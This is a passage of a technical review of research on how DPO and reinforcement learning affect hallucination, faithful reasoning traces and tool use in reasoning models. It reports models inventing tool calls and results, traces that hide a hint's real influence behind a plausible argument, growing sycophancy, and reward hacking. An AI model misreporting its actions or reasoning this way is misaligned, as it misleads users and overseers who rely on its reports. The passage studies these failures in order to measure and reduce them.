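Both of these factuality studies started from ordinary models, whereas *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained two existing 7B reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview. KnowRL is a version of GRPO that checks the facts in the reasoning trace. GPT-4o-mini splits the trace into claims and compares them with retrieved passages, and the reward includes up to 1 point depending on the share of claims that are supported. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. Ignoring the trace reward, answering therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the probability of being correct is above two thirds.

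Ren and colleagues compared KnowRL with two kinds of DPO. One used responses from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 as the chosen responses. The other followed the earlier work by Tian and colleagues, and chose the model's own responses that FActScore rated as most factual. They tested each model on 300 short factual questions from SimpleQA and 300 from its Chinese counterpart. Converted from percentages to questions, the results for the DeepSeek model are:

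| Training | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA refused | Chinese SimpleQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 234 | 61 | 205 |
| DPO, R1's responses chosen | 12 | 264 | 24 | 238 |
| DPO, own factual responses chosen | 5 | 179 | 116 | 228 |
| TruthRL | 4 | 183 | 113 | 180 |
| KnowRL | 5 | 173 | 122 | 175 |

DPO on R1's responses made the model hallucinate more. It answered 37 questions that it had previously refused, which resulted in a net 7 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones. The model probably learned to imitate R1's willingness to answer without acquiring R1's knowledge. The Skywork model's wrong answers rose by a similar amount, from 229 to 257.

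DPO on the model's own factual responses did nearly as well as KnowRL on SimpleQA, with a difference of 6 wrong answers. But the improvement did not carry over to Chinese, where wrong answers rose by 23 with DPO and fell by 30 with KnowRL. With the Skywork model, the same kind of DPO cut wrong answers on SimpleQA to 130, compared with KnowRL's 181, but left the model with one correct answer instead of seven. Its wrong answers in Chinese rose from 201 to 204, while KnowRL cut them to 157. So DPO can match or beat online training at reducing wrong answers on a single benchmark, but online training transferred better to a second language.

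None of KnowRL's gain on SimpleQA came from greater knowledge. The DeepSeek model gave 5 correct answers both before and after training, and all 61 errors it avoided became refusals. After training, it still answered 178 questions and got 173 of them wrong. A model that followed the reward's two-thirds threshold would have refused nearly all 178, so even the best method here is far from producing an honest model.

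Checking the facts in the trace may add little to these scores. TruthRL's reward doesn't check them, yet TruthRL did only slightly worse than KnowRL on the DeepSeek model and slightly better on SimpleQA with the Skywork model, where it gave 168 wrong answers and KnowRL gave 181. The reward for refusing probably accounts for most of the improvement. These tests grade only the answers, so they don't measure whether KnowRL's extra reward reduces false claims in the traces, as intended.

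Wei and colleagues trained Llama with TruthRL, which rewards only the outcome, and a judge's score for the quality of its reasoning rose from 50.2% to 56.6%. Adding a direct reward for good reasoning raised the score to 59.1% but barely changed the rate of wrong answers, which fell from 19.4% to 19.1%. Better answers and better reasoning traces are therefore related, but improving one doesn't guarantee much improvement in the other.

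### Where DPO fits in current training

Developers can use both DPO and online reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* describes a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on 200,000 pairs, then a version of GRPO. But most open projects that build reasoning models leave out preference tuning, and SmolLM3, one of the exceptions, used DPO without online reinforcement learning.

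The Olmo team tested whether the DPO stage is worth keeping. On ten benchmarks, mostly of reasoning and coding, their 7B model averaged 70.1% after fine-tuning. Adding only DPO raised the average to 72.7%, adding only reinforcement learning raised it to 71.9%, and adding DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1%. These are single runs, but they suggest that DPO gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. DPO also takes less computing power. During reinforcement learning, the 32B model's responses averaged over 10,000 tokens, and generating them took about five times as much computing power as the training itself.

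None of those ten benchmarks measures hallucination. The closest result is for PopQA, a set of short factual questions, which the team ran on both the reasoning models and the ordinary Instruct versions:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 20.8% | 24.7% | 23.7% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 33.1% | 37.0% | 31.9% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 16.5% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
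| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 23.7% | 28.5% | 25.0% |

In all four models, DPO raised the score by 4 to 5 points and reinforcement learning then lowered it. These changes are much larger than the typical variation between runs (under 0.2 points). When the team trained the 32B reasoning model for about three times as many steps, its score fell further, to 30.9%, while its maths scores kept rising.

PopQA scores don't establish that DPO makes these models more factual or that reinforcement learning makes them less so, because PopQA counts only correct answers. A model can gain by guessing more often or lose by learning to say "I don't know". The team would need to count wrong answers and refusals separately to distinguish these effects from changes in factuality. The rewards in the reinforcement learning stage covered maths, code, following instructions and general chat, but none specifically checked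 facts, so little in that stage would preserve DPO's gains.

DPO can also lead to false statements by making a model more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of such agreement in a 7B Olmo 3 model more than doubled after DPO, and reinforcement learning did not bring it back down. The preference pairs described in the paper match the Instruct version's data, so the reasoning model may behave differently. But the increase was larger with pairs that simply prefer a stronger model's response to a weaker one's than with pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and Olmo 3 Think's DPO data consist entirely of stronger-versus-weaker pairs.

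## Does DPO tie the reasoning to the evidence, and the answer to the reasoning?

A reasoning trace helps a reader check an answer only if the evidence supports the trace (grounding) and the answer depends on the trace (faithfulness). Suppose a user photographs an encyclopedia page that gives Mary Shelley's dates as 1797–1851 and asks in which year she turned 20. If the model misreads the birth year as 1796 in its trace, the trace is ungrounded, even if the answer follows from it. If the model reads 1797 correctly, the trace is grounded, but it can still be unfaithful if the answer doesn't depend on it.

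Researchers have mainly used images to test DPO's effect on grounding, because they can check a trace against a list of what the image shows. For faithfulness, they have mainly used text.

### How DPO can overlook the image

Much of the DPO work on images, including the severity-weighted method in Xu, Zhu and colleagues' *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, concerns models that write no reasoning trace. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) argues that even for these models, DPO often fails to penalise ignoring the image, because the image is part of the prompt and so is the same for both responses in a pair. If the rejected caption mentions a cat that isn't there, the model can widen the margin by mentioning cats less often, whatever the image shows.

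*Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) measures how much a model's preference margin changes when the model gets more grounding information. Models with a larger increase in this margin hallucinated less. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that some models learn which captions graders like without learning to check the image.

Writing a reasoning trace can make hallucination worse. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two reasoning models, R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka, hallucinated more on the AMBER benchmark than the ordinary model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On 300 photographs, the reasoning models also paid less attention to the image and more to the text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) found that invented content arises mainly in associative steps. For example, a model that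 has seen a kitchen counter may mention a kettle that isn't in the image.

Fang and colleagues found that when a trace named an absent object, most of the answers did too, while clean traces were almost always followed by clean answers. They call this a causal analysis, but they only observed which errors occurred together. An easy photograph would produce a clean trace and a clean answer even if neither influenced the other. A better test would be to add a kettle that isn't in the photograph to a clean trace and check whether the answer mentions it.

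### The trace's share of the margin

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Matters*, argue that ordinary DPO mostly trains the answer. Their argument starts by splitting a response into a trace c and an answer a. The probability of the whole is

π(c, a|x) = π(c|x) · π(a|x, c)

where x is the image and the question. Write ρ for a log-ratio, meaning the log of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's. The DPO margin then splits into two parts:

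margin = [ρ(c_w|x) − ρ(c_l|x)] + [ρ(a_w|x, c_w) − ρ(a_l|x, c_l)]

The first bracket compares the traces and the second compares the answers. The loss depends only on their sum, so it can decrease substantially while the first bracket barely changes.

To see whether this happens, Kong and colleagues tracked the two parts while training with OPA-DPO, which fine-tunes the model on corrected responses before DPO. The preference gap grew faster on the answers than on the traces. They then trained a version on pairs that shared a trace and differed only in the answer, which makes the trace bracket zero. Yet this version hallucinated about as often as ordinary OPA-DPO. After ordinary OPA-DPO, the traces still named absent objects more often than the answers did.

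The evidence is only suggestive. The test is too small to detect a difference of a few points, so the trace labels may have had an effect despite the similar scores. The measure, CHAIR_S, also tends to penalise longer text, so if the traces are longer than the answers, that alone could make them score worse.

### Comparing one answer after two traces

Kong and colleagues' method, Reasoning-Conditioned DPO (RC-DPO), keeps the DPO loss and adds a second one. The added loss takes the preferred answer a_w and compares its probability after a good trace c_w with its probability after a corrupted trace c_l:

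L_RC = −log σ(β · [ρ(a_w|x, c_w) − ρ(a_w|x, c_l)])

L = L_DPO + λ · L_RC

They set both β and λ to 0.1. Ordinary DPO compares two different answers, so the model can lower the loss by favouring a_w regardless of the trace. L_RC compares the same answer after two different traces. Favouring the answer equally after both leaves the loss unchanged, so the model has to respond to the difference between the traces to lower it.

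In the example of the photographed page, suppose the reference model gives the answer 1817 a probability of 90% after a good trace. After a corrupted trace, it still gives 1817 a probability of 60% because it has partly memorized the date. After some training, the probabilities are 95% and 30%.

- Log-ratio after the good trace: log(0.95/0.90) = 0.05
- Log-ratio after the corrupted trace: log(0.30/0.60) = −0.69
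- Difference: 0.75
- Loss: −log σ(0.1 × 0.75) = 0.656, down from 0.693

Nearly all the improvement comes from making a correct answer less likely after a bad trace. The model now relies more on its trace, but it is also worse at recovering from a bad one. After a good trace, the correct answer already has a probability of 90%, which can't rise by much. A long caption starts with a much lower probability, which leaves more room for it to rise after a good trace.

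The added loss doesn't contain π(c|x), the probability of writing a trace, so it directly trains how the answer depends on a given trace, not how often the model writes bad traces. Any direct training towards grounded traces comes from the ordinary DPO loss and depends on the quality of the pairs. The added loss can still affect the traces indirectly, because the model uses the same weights to write the trace and the answer.

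### Making good and bad traces

Kong and colleagues first fine-tune the model on 10,000 examples so that it writes its trace in numbered steps, then build preference pairs from 5,000 examples.

The good traces come from Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many partial traces and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Each node in the tree is a partial trace, and each search round has four stages:

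1. Starting from the question, move repeatedly to the child node s′ with the highest value of Q(s′) + α√(log N(s) / (N(s′) + ε)), where Q is a node's average score so far, N is its number of visits, s is the current node, and ε is a tiny constant. The square root favours nodes that the search has rarely visited, and α sets how strongly.
2. Add up to three possible next steps.
3. Let the model finish the trace and answer, and have a second model, Qwen3-VL, score the result.
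4. Update the average score of every node on the path.

After at most 30 rounds, the trace and answer with the highest score become c_w and a_w.

Qwen3-VL splits the text into claims, checks each against the image, and gives a score of 2 for no hallucination, 1 for minor problems and 0 for major ones. Its instructions are to ignore completeness and to treat unnecessary statements as hallucinations, so a cautious trace that mentions three obvious objects can score higher than a detailed trace with one doubtful claim.

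To make the corrupted traces, Kong and colleagues sample an ordinary response and measure the attention from each word of its trace to the image. They then delete the 20% of words with the highest scores. This might remove "page" and "1797" from "The page gives her birth year as 1797".

This produces a trace with gaps rather than a fluent trace with a false claim. The model could partly satisfy the added loss by noticing broken sentences, which is easy to do without the image. Kong and colleagues suggest adding subtler faults, such as logical inconsistencies, in later work. Fluent traces with a single wrong date would also be closer to the errors that reasoning models make.

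### What RC-DPO gained

Kong and colleagues had four 7-billion-parameter models describe 300 photographs. These are the shares of captions that mention at least one object not in the photograph. RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO are versions of DPO designed for models without reasoning traces.

| Model | Untrained | RLAIF-V | OPA-DPO | RC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7% | 38.0% | 40.0% | 21.7% |
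| MM-Eureka | 34.0% | 33.3% | 29.0% | 21.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 30.7% | 33.0% | 30.3% | 18.7% |
| OpenVLThinker | 31.7% | 27.3% | 27.0% | 24.3% |

On R1-Onevision, both older methods appear to increase hallucination, RLAIF-V by 1.3 percentage points (4 captions) and OPA-DPO by 3.3 points (10 captions), but these increases are within sampling error. A share p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.8 points for p = 0.367 and n = 300. The standard error of the difference between two such shares is about 4 points, so a difference of less than about 8 points could easily be chance.

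RC-DPO's 15-point drop on R1-Onevision is 45 captions and about four standard errors. The drops on MM-Eureka and ThinkLite-VL are about 3.5 standard errors. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for any of these. The drop on OpenVLThinker is about two standard errors, and RC-DPO's lead over OPA-DPO there is only 8 captions. (This calculation treats the captions as independent samples. If the models described the same photographs, the true error is probably somewhat smaller. It doesn't cover variation between training runs.)

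Across all four models, 399 of 1,200 captions named an absent object before training. The count was 395 after RLAIF-V, 379 after OPA-DPO and 258 after RC-DPO. The older versions of DPO, RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO, therefore did little for these reasoning models. The evidence supports this conclusion better than the stronger claim that they did harm.

The scores appear to cover the whole output, including the trace. If so, after RC-DPO at most 21.7% of R1-Onevision's traces named an object that was not in the image, so the method improved the grounding of both the traces and the answers.

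Part of the gain comes from mentioning fewer objects. On AMBER's captioning test, the share of annotated objects that R1-Onevision mentioned fell from 63.7% to 59.5%, as one would expect when the grader ignores completeness. But the share of responses with a hallucination fell much more, from 35.6% to 20.8%, so mentioning fewer objects probably explains only a small part of the gain.

On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades open-ended answers about images, the hallucination rate fell for all four models. MM-Eureka's fell from 54.2% to 40.6% and ThinkLite-VL's from 68.8% to 43.8%. Judging by the percentages, each model answered 96 questions, which is too few to be certain of most of the individual drops, but the four models together gave 58 fewer hallucinated answers out of 384.

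A large gain on yes-or-no questions is less convincing. Kong and colleagues report that R1-Onevision's accuracy on AMBER rose from 70.2% to 85.3% after training. But Fang and colleagues measured the same model at 81.5% without that training, using another model to extract the answer when a response didn't start with "yes" or "no". Much of the 15-point gain may therefore come from R1-Onevision learning to answer in the expected format.

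### Which part of RC-DPO helped?

Kong and colleagues removed the added loss, the tree search and the word deletion in turn. Hallucination rose each time, and most when they removed the added loss. This is surprising because that loss does not train the model to write better traces. Learning to predict the answer from a good trace may require the model to represent the image and the trace more accurately, which also improves the traces it writes. Scoring the traces separately, with and without the added loss, would test this.

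Hallucination was lowest when the added loss had a weight of λ = 0.1, and it rose at larger weights. Deleting 20% of the words worked better than deleting more or fewer.

All three ablations keep the first fine-tuning stage. The prompt for that stage specifies one step at a time, with each step based on visible evidence and no speculation. In the paper's examples, the RC-DPO model writes short numbered steps, while the other models write free-flowing descriptions. A run with this fine-tuning but no preference training would show how much of the 15-point drop comes from the format.

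### Training the trace directly

Fang and colleagues' method, C3PO, does train the model to write better traces. (Five of the researchers also worked on RC-DPO.) C3PO first shortens the model's own traces, using a separate program that scores each token's importance and drops the lowest-scoring 10%. It then fine-tunes the model on the shortened traces.

For the preference pairs, Qwen3-VL corrects hallucinations in a trace with as few changes as possible, using the image and a reference answer. The corrected trace is the chosen one. It competes with three rejected traces: one that the model wrote normally, one that it wrote with 30% of the image masked, and one that it wrote under instructions to invent details. For each rejected trace, the added loss is

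L_RE = −log σ(β · [ρ(c_w|x) − ρ(c_l|x)])

This loss trains only the trace bracket of the DPO margin, so the model can't lower it by improving the answer alone. The full method also includes ordinary DPO on the whole response and a term that helps keep the chosen trace from becoming less likely.

These are the shares of captions with an absent object, again on 300 photographs per model:

| Model | Untrained | Shortening only | RLAIF-V | OPA-DPO | C3PO |
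|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.0% |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 41.7% | 35.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0% | 40.7% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| MM-R1 | 37.0% | 35.3% | 38.7% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| ThinkLite | 41.7% | 41.3% | 40.3% | 40.0% | 38.0% |
| All five | 40.0% | 39.4% | 39.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% |

C3PO has the lowest rate for every model, but no single improvement exceeds the sampling error. The overall drop of 3.3 points is a little under two standard errors. Fang and colleagues also chose the weight of the ordinary DPO loss separately for each model, apparently using the same captioning benchmarks they report, which tends to make the results look better than they are.

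AMBER's yes-or-no questions give better evidence. There are more than 15,000 of them, so the standard error of a difference is only about 0.4 points. C3PO raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points in four models and by 0.4 in R1-Onevision. C3PO probably reduces hallucination, but only slightly. The scores on these questions cover only the answers, so they don't show whether the traces improved too.

The C3PO ablation results differ from Kong and colleagues'. On Orsta-R1, removing the trace loss raised hallucination from 35.3% to 37.3%, while removing ordinary DPO on the whole response raised it to 39.7%. These differences are also small enough to be due to chance. Fang and colleagues offer a proof that better traces improve the balance between compact and useful information, but the proof assumes that training makes the trace more informative about the correct answer, and only experiments can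 show whether DPO does this.

The two papers' scores are not directly comparable. Untrained MM-Eureka scored 34.0% in Kong and colleagues' tests and 44.0% in Fang and colleagues', and ThinkLite's scores differ by 11 points. These gaps are probably too large to be chance, so the prompts or output lengths may have differed. RC-DPO cut MM-Eureka's rate by 12.7 points and C3PO cut it by 4.0, each measured against its own paper's baseline.

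### Why a true trace can go unused

When a model writes its answer, it can still read the original prompt as well as the trace. It can therefore take the answer straight from the prompt, or from memory that the prompt triggers, and leave the trace as decoration. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe three properties of a faithful trace, with P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer:

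- Sufficiency: the trace contains enough information to determine the answer, so H(A|C), the uncertainty about the answer given the trace, is low.
- Completeness: the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known, so the mutual information I(P; A|C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

The good Shelley trace is sufficient, because anyone who reads "1797 + 20 = 1817" can give the answer. If the model had memorised 1817, the trace would still be sufficient and true but not necessary. Fact-checking would not reveal this, because the fault is in how the model uses the trace.

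Completeness can fail when the prompt contains a misleading hint. Jia and colleagues added hints to difficult science questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's did so in only 54.3%. In many of the other cases, a reader would see a plausible argument for an answer that came from the hint.

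Ordinary DPO doesn't discourage this shortcut from prompt to answer. If the chosen response has a good trace and a good answer, the loss falls as both become more likely, whether or not one depends on the other. Jia and colleagues change the update in online reinforcement learning. One of their methods prevents the answer tokens from attending to the prompt during the update, so the model has to learn to get the answer from the trace. Another leaves the computation unchanged but blocks the part of the gradient that would strengthen the direct path from prompt to answer. They report that their methods made shortcuts and reward hacking more visible in the traces, but they did not test these changes with DPO.

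### FRODO

The first substantial attempt to train faithfulness with preference pairs was FRODO, from Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*. They began by testing how strongly twelve language models relied on their traces. One question was whether the god Poseidon is similar to Vulcan. They changed Vulcan to Neptune, generated a trace for the new question, and placed it under the original one. If the model switches from "no" to "yes", its answer follows the trace. The indirect effect is the resulting fall in accuracy:

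indirect effect = accuracy with the original trace − accuracy with the altered trace

GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when its reasoning steps were altered. On grade-school maths, its indirect effect was 21 points, against 56 for the weaker ChatGPT. Part of the reason is that GPT-4 often identified the altered steps as wrong and then reasoned correctly. A low score can therefore mean either that a model ignores its trace or that it checks the trace and rejects it, and the test can't distinguish the two. A model that followed any trace, even a wrong one, would get an excellent score.

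The effect also weakened as problems needed more steps. For ChatGPT, it fell from about 66 points on two-step maths problems to 25 on seven-step ones. If this trend continued, faithfulness would be a much bigger problem in traces with hundreds of steps.

FRODO uses two small models. One writes the trace, and Paul and colleagues train it with SFT and then DPO. GPT-3 supplies both the chosen traces, which are correct, and the rejected ones, which are irrelevant or lead to a different answer. The other model reads the question and the trace and writes the answer. Its training combines three losses:

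- −log P(y_w|x, r_w), which teaches it to give the correct answer y_w after a correct trace r_w.
- −log P(y_l|x, r_l), which teaches it to give the wrong answer y_l after a trace r_l that leads there.
- max(0, 1 − [s(r_w) − s(r_l)]), with s(r) standing for the score that the model gives the correct answer after a trace r. It teaches the model to score that answer at least 1 point higher after the correct trace.

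The paper prints the last formula with the opposite sign, which would train the model to do the reverse of what the text describes. Like RC-DPO, this loss compares one answer after two traces. The loss on wrong answers makes the trade-off explicit, because it trains the model to follow a bad trace to a bad conclusion.

Paul and colleagues used the indirect effect to measure how much a 3-billion-parameter model's answers relied on its reasoning trace. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the effect was 32.2 points with fine-tuning on traces and 39.9 with FRODO. Removing FRODO's loss on wrong answers lowered the effect to 34.6, and removing its ranking loss lowered it to 36.2. On another dataset, FRODO gained only 2 points.

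FRODO shows that training can make an answer depend more on a trace, but the evidence is for its other losses rather than for DPO. DPO trained only the model that writes the traces, and Paul and colleagues didn't measure the indirect effect without it. Removing DPO lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average. When they read 100 traces from each method, DPO's were relevant 77% and 59% of the time on two datasets, compared with 74% and 54% for fine-tuning, and these differences are within sampling error.

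### FRIT

Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues (2025), in *FRIT*, apply DPO to faithfulness more directly, with a single model and no human labels. They replace one step of a trace with an unrelated fact in the same writing style, let the model continue from there, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, they count the step as causally important. A trace's faithfulness score is the share of its steps that are causally important.

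They make each preference pair from a trace that the model has written:

1. For the chosen trace, test the steps in order. Keep each important step. If a step is unimportant, delete it and everything after it, and have the model rewrite the rest until it reaches the same answer with an important step in that place.
2. For the rejected trace, take the original and replace one random step with an unrelated fact.

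Both traces end in the same answer, so the pair doesn't directly reward accuracy. Swaroop and colleagues trained for three rounds with 480 pairs each. These are their results, with standard errors over four runs:

| Model and dataset | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 63.2 ± 0.8 | 66.6 ± 0.3 | 35.0 | 42.6 |
| Mistral-7B, SVAMP | 43.9 ± 1.0 | 45.4 ± 1.2 | 82.0 | 82.2 |
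| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 83.9 ± 0.7 | 84.7 ± 0.9 | 27.4 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 32.9 ± 2.6 | 33.6 ± 5.0 | 91.4 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 26.9 ± 3.1 | 27.3 ± 3.2 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 39.6 ± 4.6 | 41.1 ± 2.4 | 44.0 | 50.0 |

Only Mistral's 3.4-point gain on GSM8K is clearly larger than the noise. All six scores rose both on this test and on an older one that leaves the later steps unchanged, so there may be a small general effect. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that accuracy improved because the traces became more faithful. But Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 4.6 points with almost no measured change in faithfulness, so something else probably explains at least that gain.

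The test can miss an answer's dependence on the trace. Suppose it replaces "Mary Shelley, born 1797" with a fact about the Danube. A capable model may write in the next step that Shelley was born in 1797, add 20, and answer 1817. The answer still depends on the trace, but the test marks the replaced step as unimportant because the model restored the missing fact. This may be why Qwen3-8B, which is far better at GSM8K, looks so much less faithful than Mistral.

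Random sampling has the opposite effect. The models chose their tokens partly at random, so an unreliable model will sometimes change its answer even if nobody alters the trace, which would inflate Mistral's scores. A simple control would be to let the model continue from the original step and count how often the answer changes. The StrategyQA scores look particularly unreliable, since guessing on yes-or-no questions should give about 50% accuracy and Mistral got 27.4%.

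The model may also learn something easier than faithfulness from the pairs. Each rejected trace contains a fact unrelated to the question, so the model can learn to avoid irrelevant facts without relying more on the relevant ones.

Faithfulness labels also go out of date during training, unlike a label that marks a birth year as false, because whether the model uses a step depends on its current weights. Swaroop and colleagues call this faithfulness drift and make new pairs before each round to limit it. The repeated testing and rewriting takes a lot of compute, and would take far more for a trace with hundreds of steps.

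### Faithful by which test?

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on one test of faithfulness improves results on the others. They had three ordinary models of 4 to 8 billion parameters write several traces per question, scored the traces with one test, and used the best- and worst-scoring traces as a DPO pair. Four of their tests alter the trace by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with meaningless symbols, or paraphrasing it. The answer should change in every case except the paraphrase. Another kind of test removes the knowledge behind a step from the model's weights and checks whether the answer changes.

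DPO raised the scores by 0.020 on average, and fine-tuning on the best traces alone raised them by 0.013. Most of these scores run from −1 to 1, so both gains are small. DPO's larger gain suggests that the rejected traces add useful information. Training did not reduce accuracy overall.

Gains on one alteration test carried over to another in 96 of 144 cases, compared with about 72 expected by chance. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrase result worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that learning to react to changes in a trace can also make a model react to harmless rewording. Training on the knowledge-removal test transferred better, improving results on the other kinds of test in 47 of 55 cases.

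A higher faithfulness score after DPO therefore mainly shows that the model does better on that particular test. Nobody has a record of a model's true reasoning to check the tests against. The most transferable test is also hard to use on mathematics, because removing what a model knows about Mary Shelley's birth affects few other questions, but suppressing the number 20 or the plus sign would disrupt unrelated sums.

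## Does DPO teach a model to admit a missing tool or its own mistake?

Many reasoning models can use tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. The model writes a request, a program runs the tool, and the model reads the result. If a task needs a tool that the model doesn't have, the honest response is to say so. Inventing the tool or its output is called a tool hallucination. For example, a model with only a calculator might claim to have found Mary Shelley's birth year, 1797, in a library catalogue. This is a hallucination even though the date is correct, because the model never consulted a catalogue.

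### Requests that no available tool can answer

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 296 tools, with two requests for each. In one test, the model has no tools and the user asks it to use a specific one by name. In the other, it has a single irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Annotators removed requests that a model could partly answer from memory, so the only correct response is to decline. DeepSeek-R1 judges each response and counts it as a hallucination if the model claims to use the missing tool, makes up a new one, or answers anyway. When a user asked for a restaurant's address, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have looked it up and gave "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

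Yin and colleagues then trained this model with GRPO on synthetic tasks that require several tool calls. One run had the model reason before it called a tool, and the other left the reasoning out. The first two columns of numbers are hallucination rates:

| Training | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| GRPO without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
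| GRPO with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The two runs used the same data, reward and settings, so Yin and colleagues link most of the increase to the reasoning step. However, the run with reasoning also learned much more, with its task reward rising by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other run. A model that gets better at using tools may also start to use them too readily. Comparing the two runs at the same task reward would help separate these explanations.

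Other experiments in the paper avoid this problem. GRPO on grade-school maths, with no tools involved, also raised both hallucination rates. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, with no further training, raised its rate with an irrelevant tool from 36.2% to 56.8%. Yin and colleagues compared eight pairs of models or settings on both tests, and the reasoning version hallucinated more in all 16 comparisons. Some gaps were tiny, such as Qwen3-8B's rise from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tool available, a difference of four responses. Rates were far lower in some larger models, such as the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2, whose rate with no tool rose from 1.0% to 4.4%, so a rate of 90% is not typical of reasoning models.

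The paper's explanation of what happens inside the model is less convincing. Yin and colleagues suggest that training on reasoning damages the parts of the model that handle tools. After the maths training, the model's internal representations of tool requests had changed considerably, while those of maths problems had barely changed. But in the model trained on tool tasks, which hallucinated most, the representations of both changed by similar amounts.

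### The DPO repair

Yin and colleagues tried to repair the model they had trained with reasoning. They first added an instruction not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide. Separately, they trained the model with DPO on two kinds of pairs:

- If the necessary tool is missing, the chosen response admits it and the rejected one invents the tool and its output.
- If the tool is available, the chosen response calls it correctly and the rejected one declines to help.

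The pairs with an available tool are there to stop the model from learning to refuse everything.

| Model | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After GRPO with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With the added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The instruction had almost no effect. DPO undid a little over 60% of the increase in hallucination on both tests and kept about half of the gain in task reward, so the model still hallucinated more than the original but was better at using tools.

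A developer could get a similar compromise without DPO by sending 52% of requests to the GRPO model and the rest to the original. This mixture would have the same average reward as the DPO model, 0.34, and would hallucinate about 64% of the time with no tool and 78% with an irrelevant one. DPO's rates are 7 to 8 percentage points lower, so it did somewhat better than partly reversing the GRPO training would.

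### Is the loss of skill unavoidable?

According to the paper's abstract, reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) repeats the finding as a trade-off with no known resolution. The evidence comes from one model and one DPO recipe. The appendix gives the DPO formula but no value for β, no number of preference pairs and no comparison of settings, so the experiment shows the trade-off for one setup but doesn't establish the best that DPO can do.

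The size of the change suggests that DPO had not reached its limit. With no tool available, the odds of an honest response rose about sevenfold, from 0.11 to 0.79. If β was 0.1, then under the odds rule, training to the optimum would produce that change with a grader who preferred honesty in only 55% of comparisons. In the training pairs, the honest response was always the preferred one, so either training stopped early or what the model learned carried over only partly to the test requests. More training or a different β might reduce hallucination further, but nobody has measured the effect on task reward.

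The choice of pairs may explain some of the lost skill. The pairs with an available tool teach the model to call it instead of refusing, but they don't contrast a correct call with a slightly wrong one. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) included such contrasts in *When2Call*. They made extra rejected responses by removing required details from a correct call, changing its values, or dropping one of several calls. They trained with reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), a variant of DPO that accounts for how much better the chosen response is.

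Their test includes 258 questions that need a tool when none is available. The model chooses between calling a tool, asking for more information, declining, and answering directly, and its choice is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. The other columns come from a separate benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard:

| Model and training | Invented tool calls | Accuracy when the right tool is available | Accuracy when only irrelevant tools are available |
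|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ordinary tool data | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, SFT with the new data | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B, RPO with the new data | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| 4B, ordinary tool data | 16% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, SFT with the new data | 4.3% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, RPO with the new data | 1.9% | 54.0% | 77.4% |

In the 8B model, RPO nearly eliminated invented tool calls without reducing accuracy. The 4B model lost 4 points of accuracy with RPO, compared with 6 when fine-tuned on the new data. A low KL penalty of 0.05 worked best.

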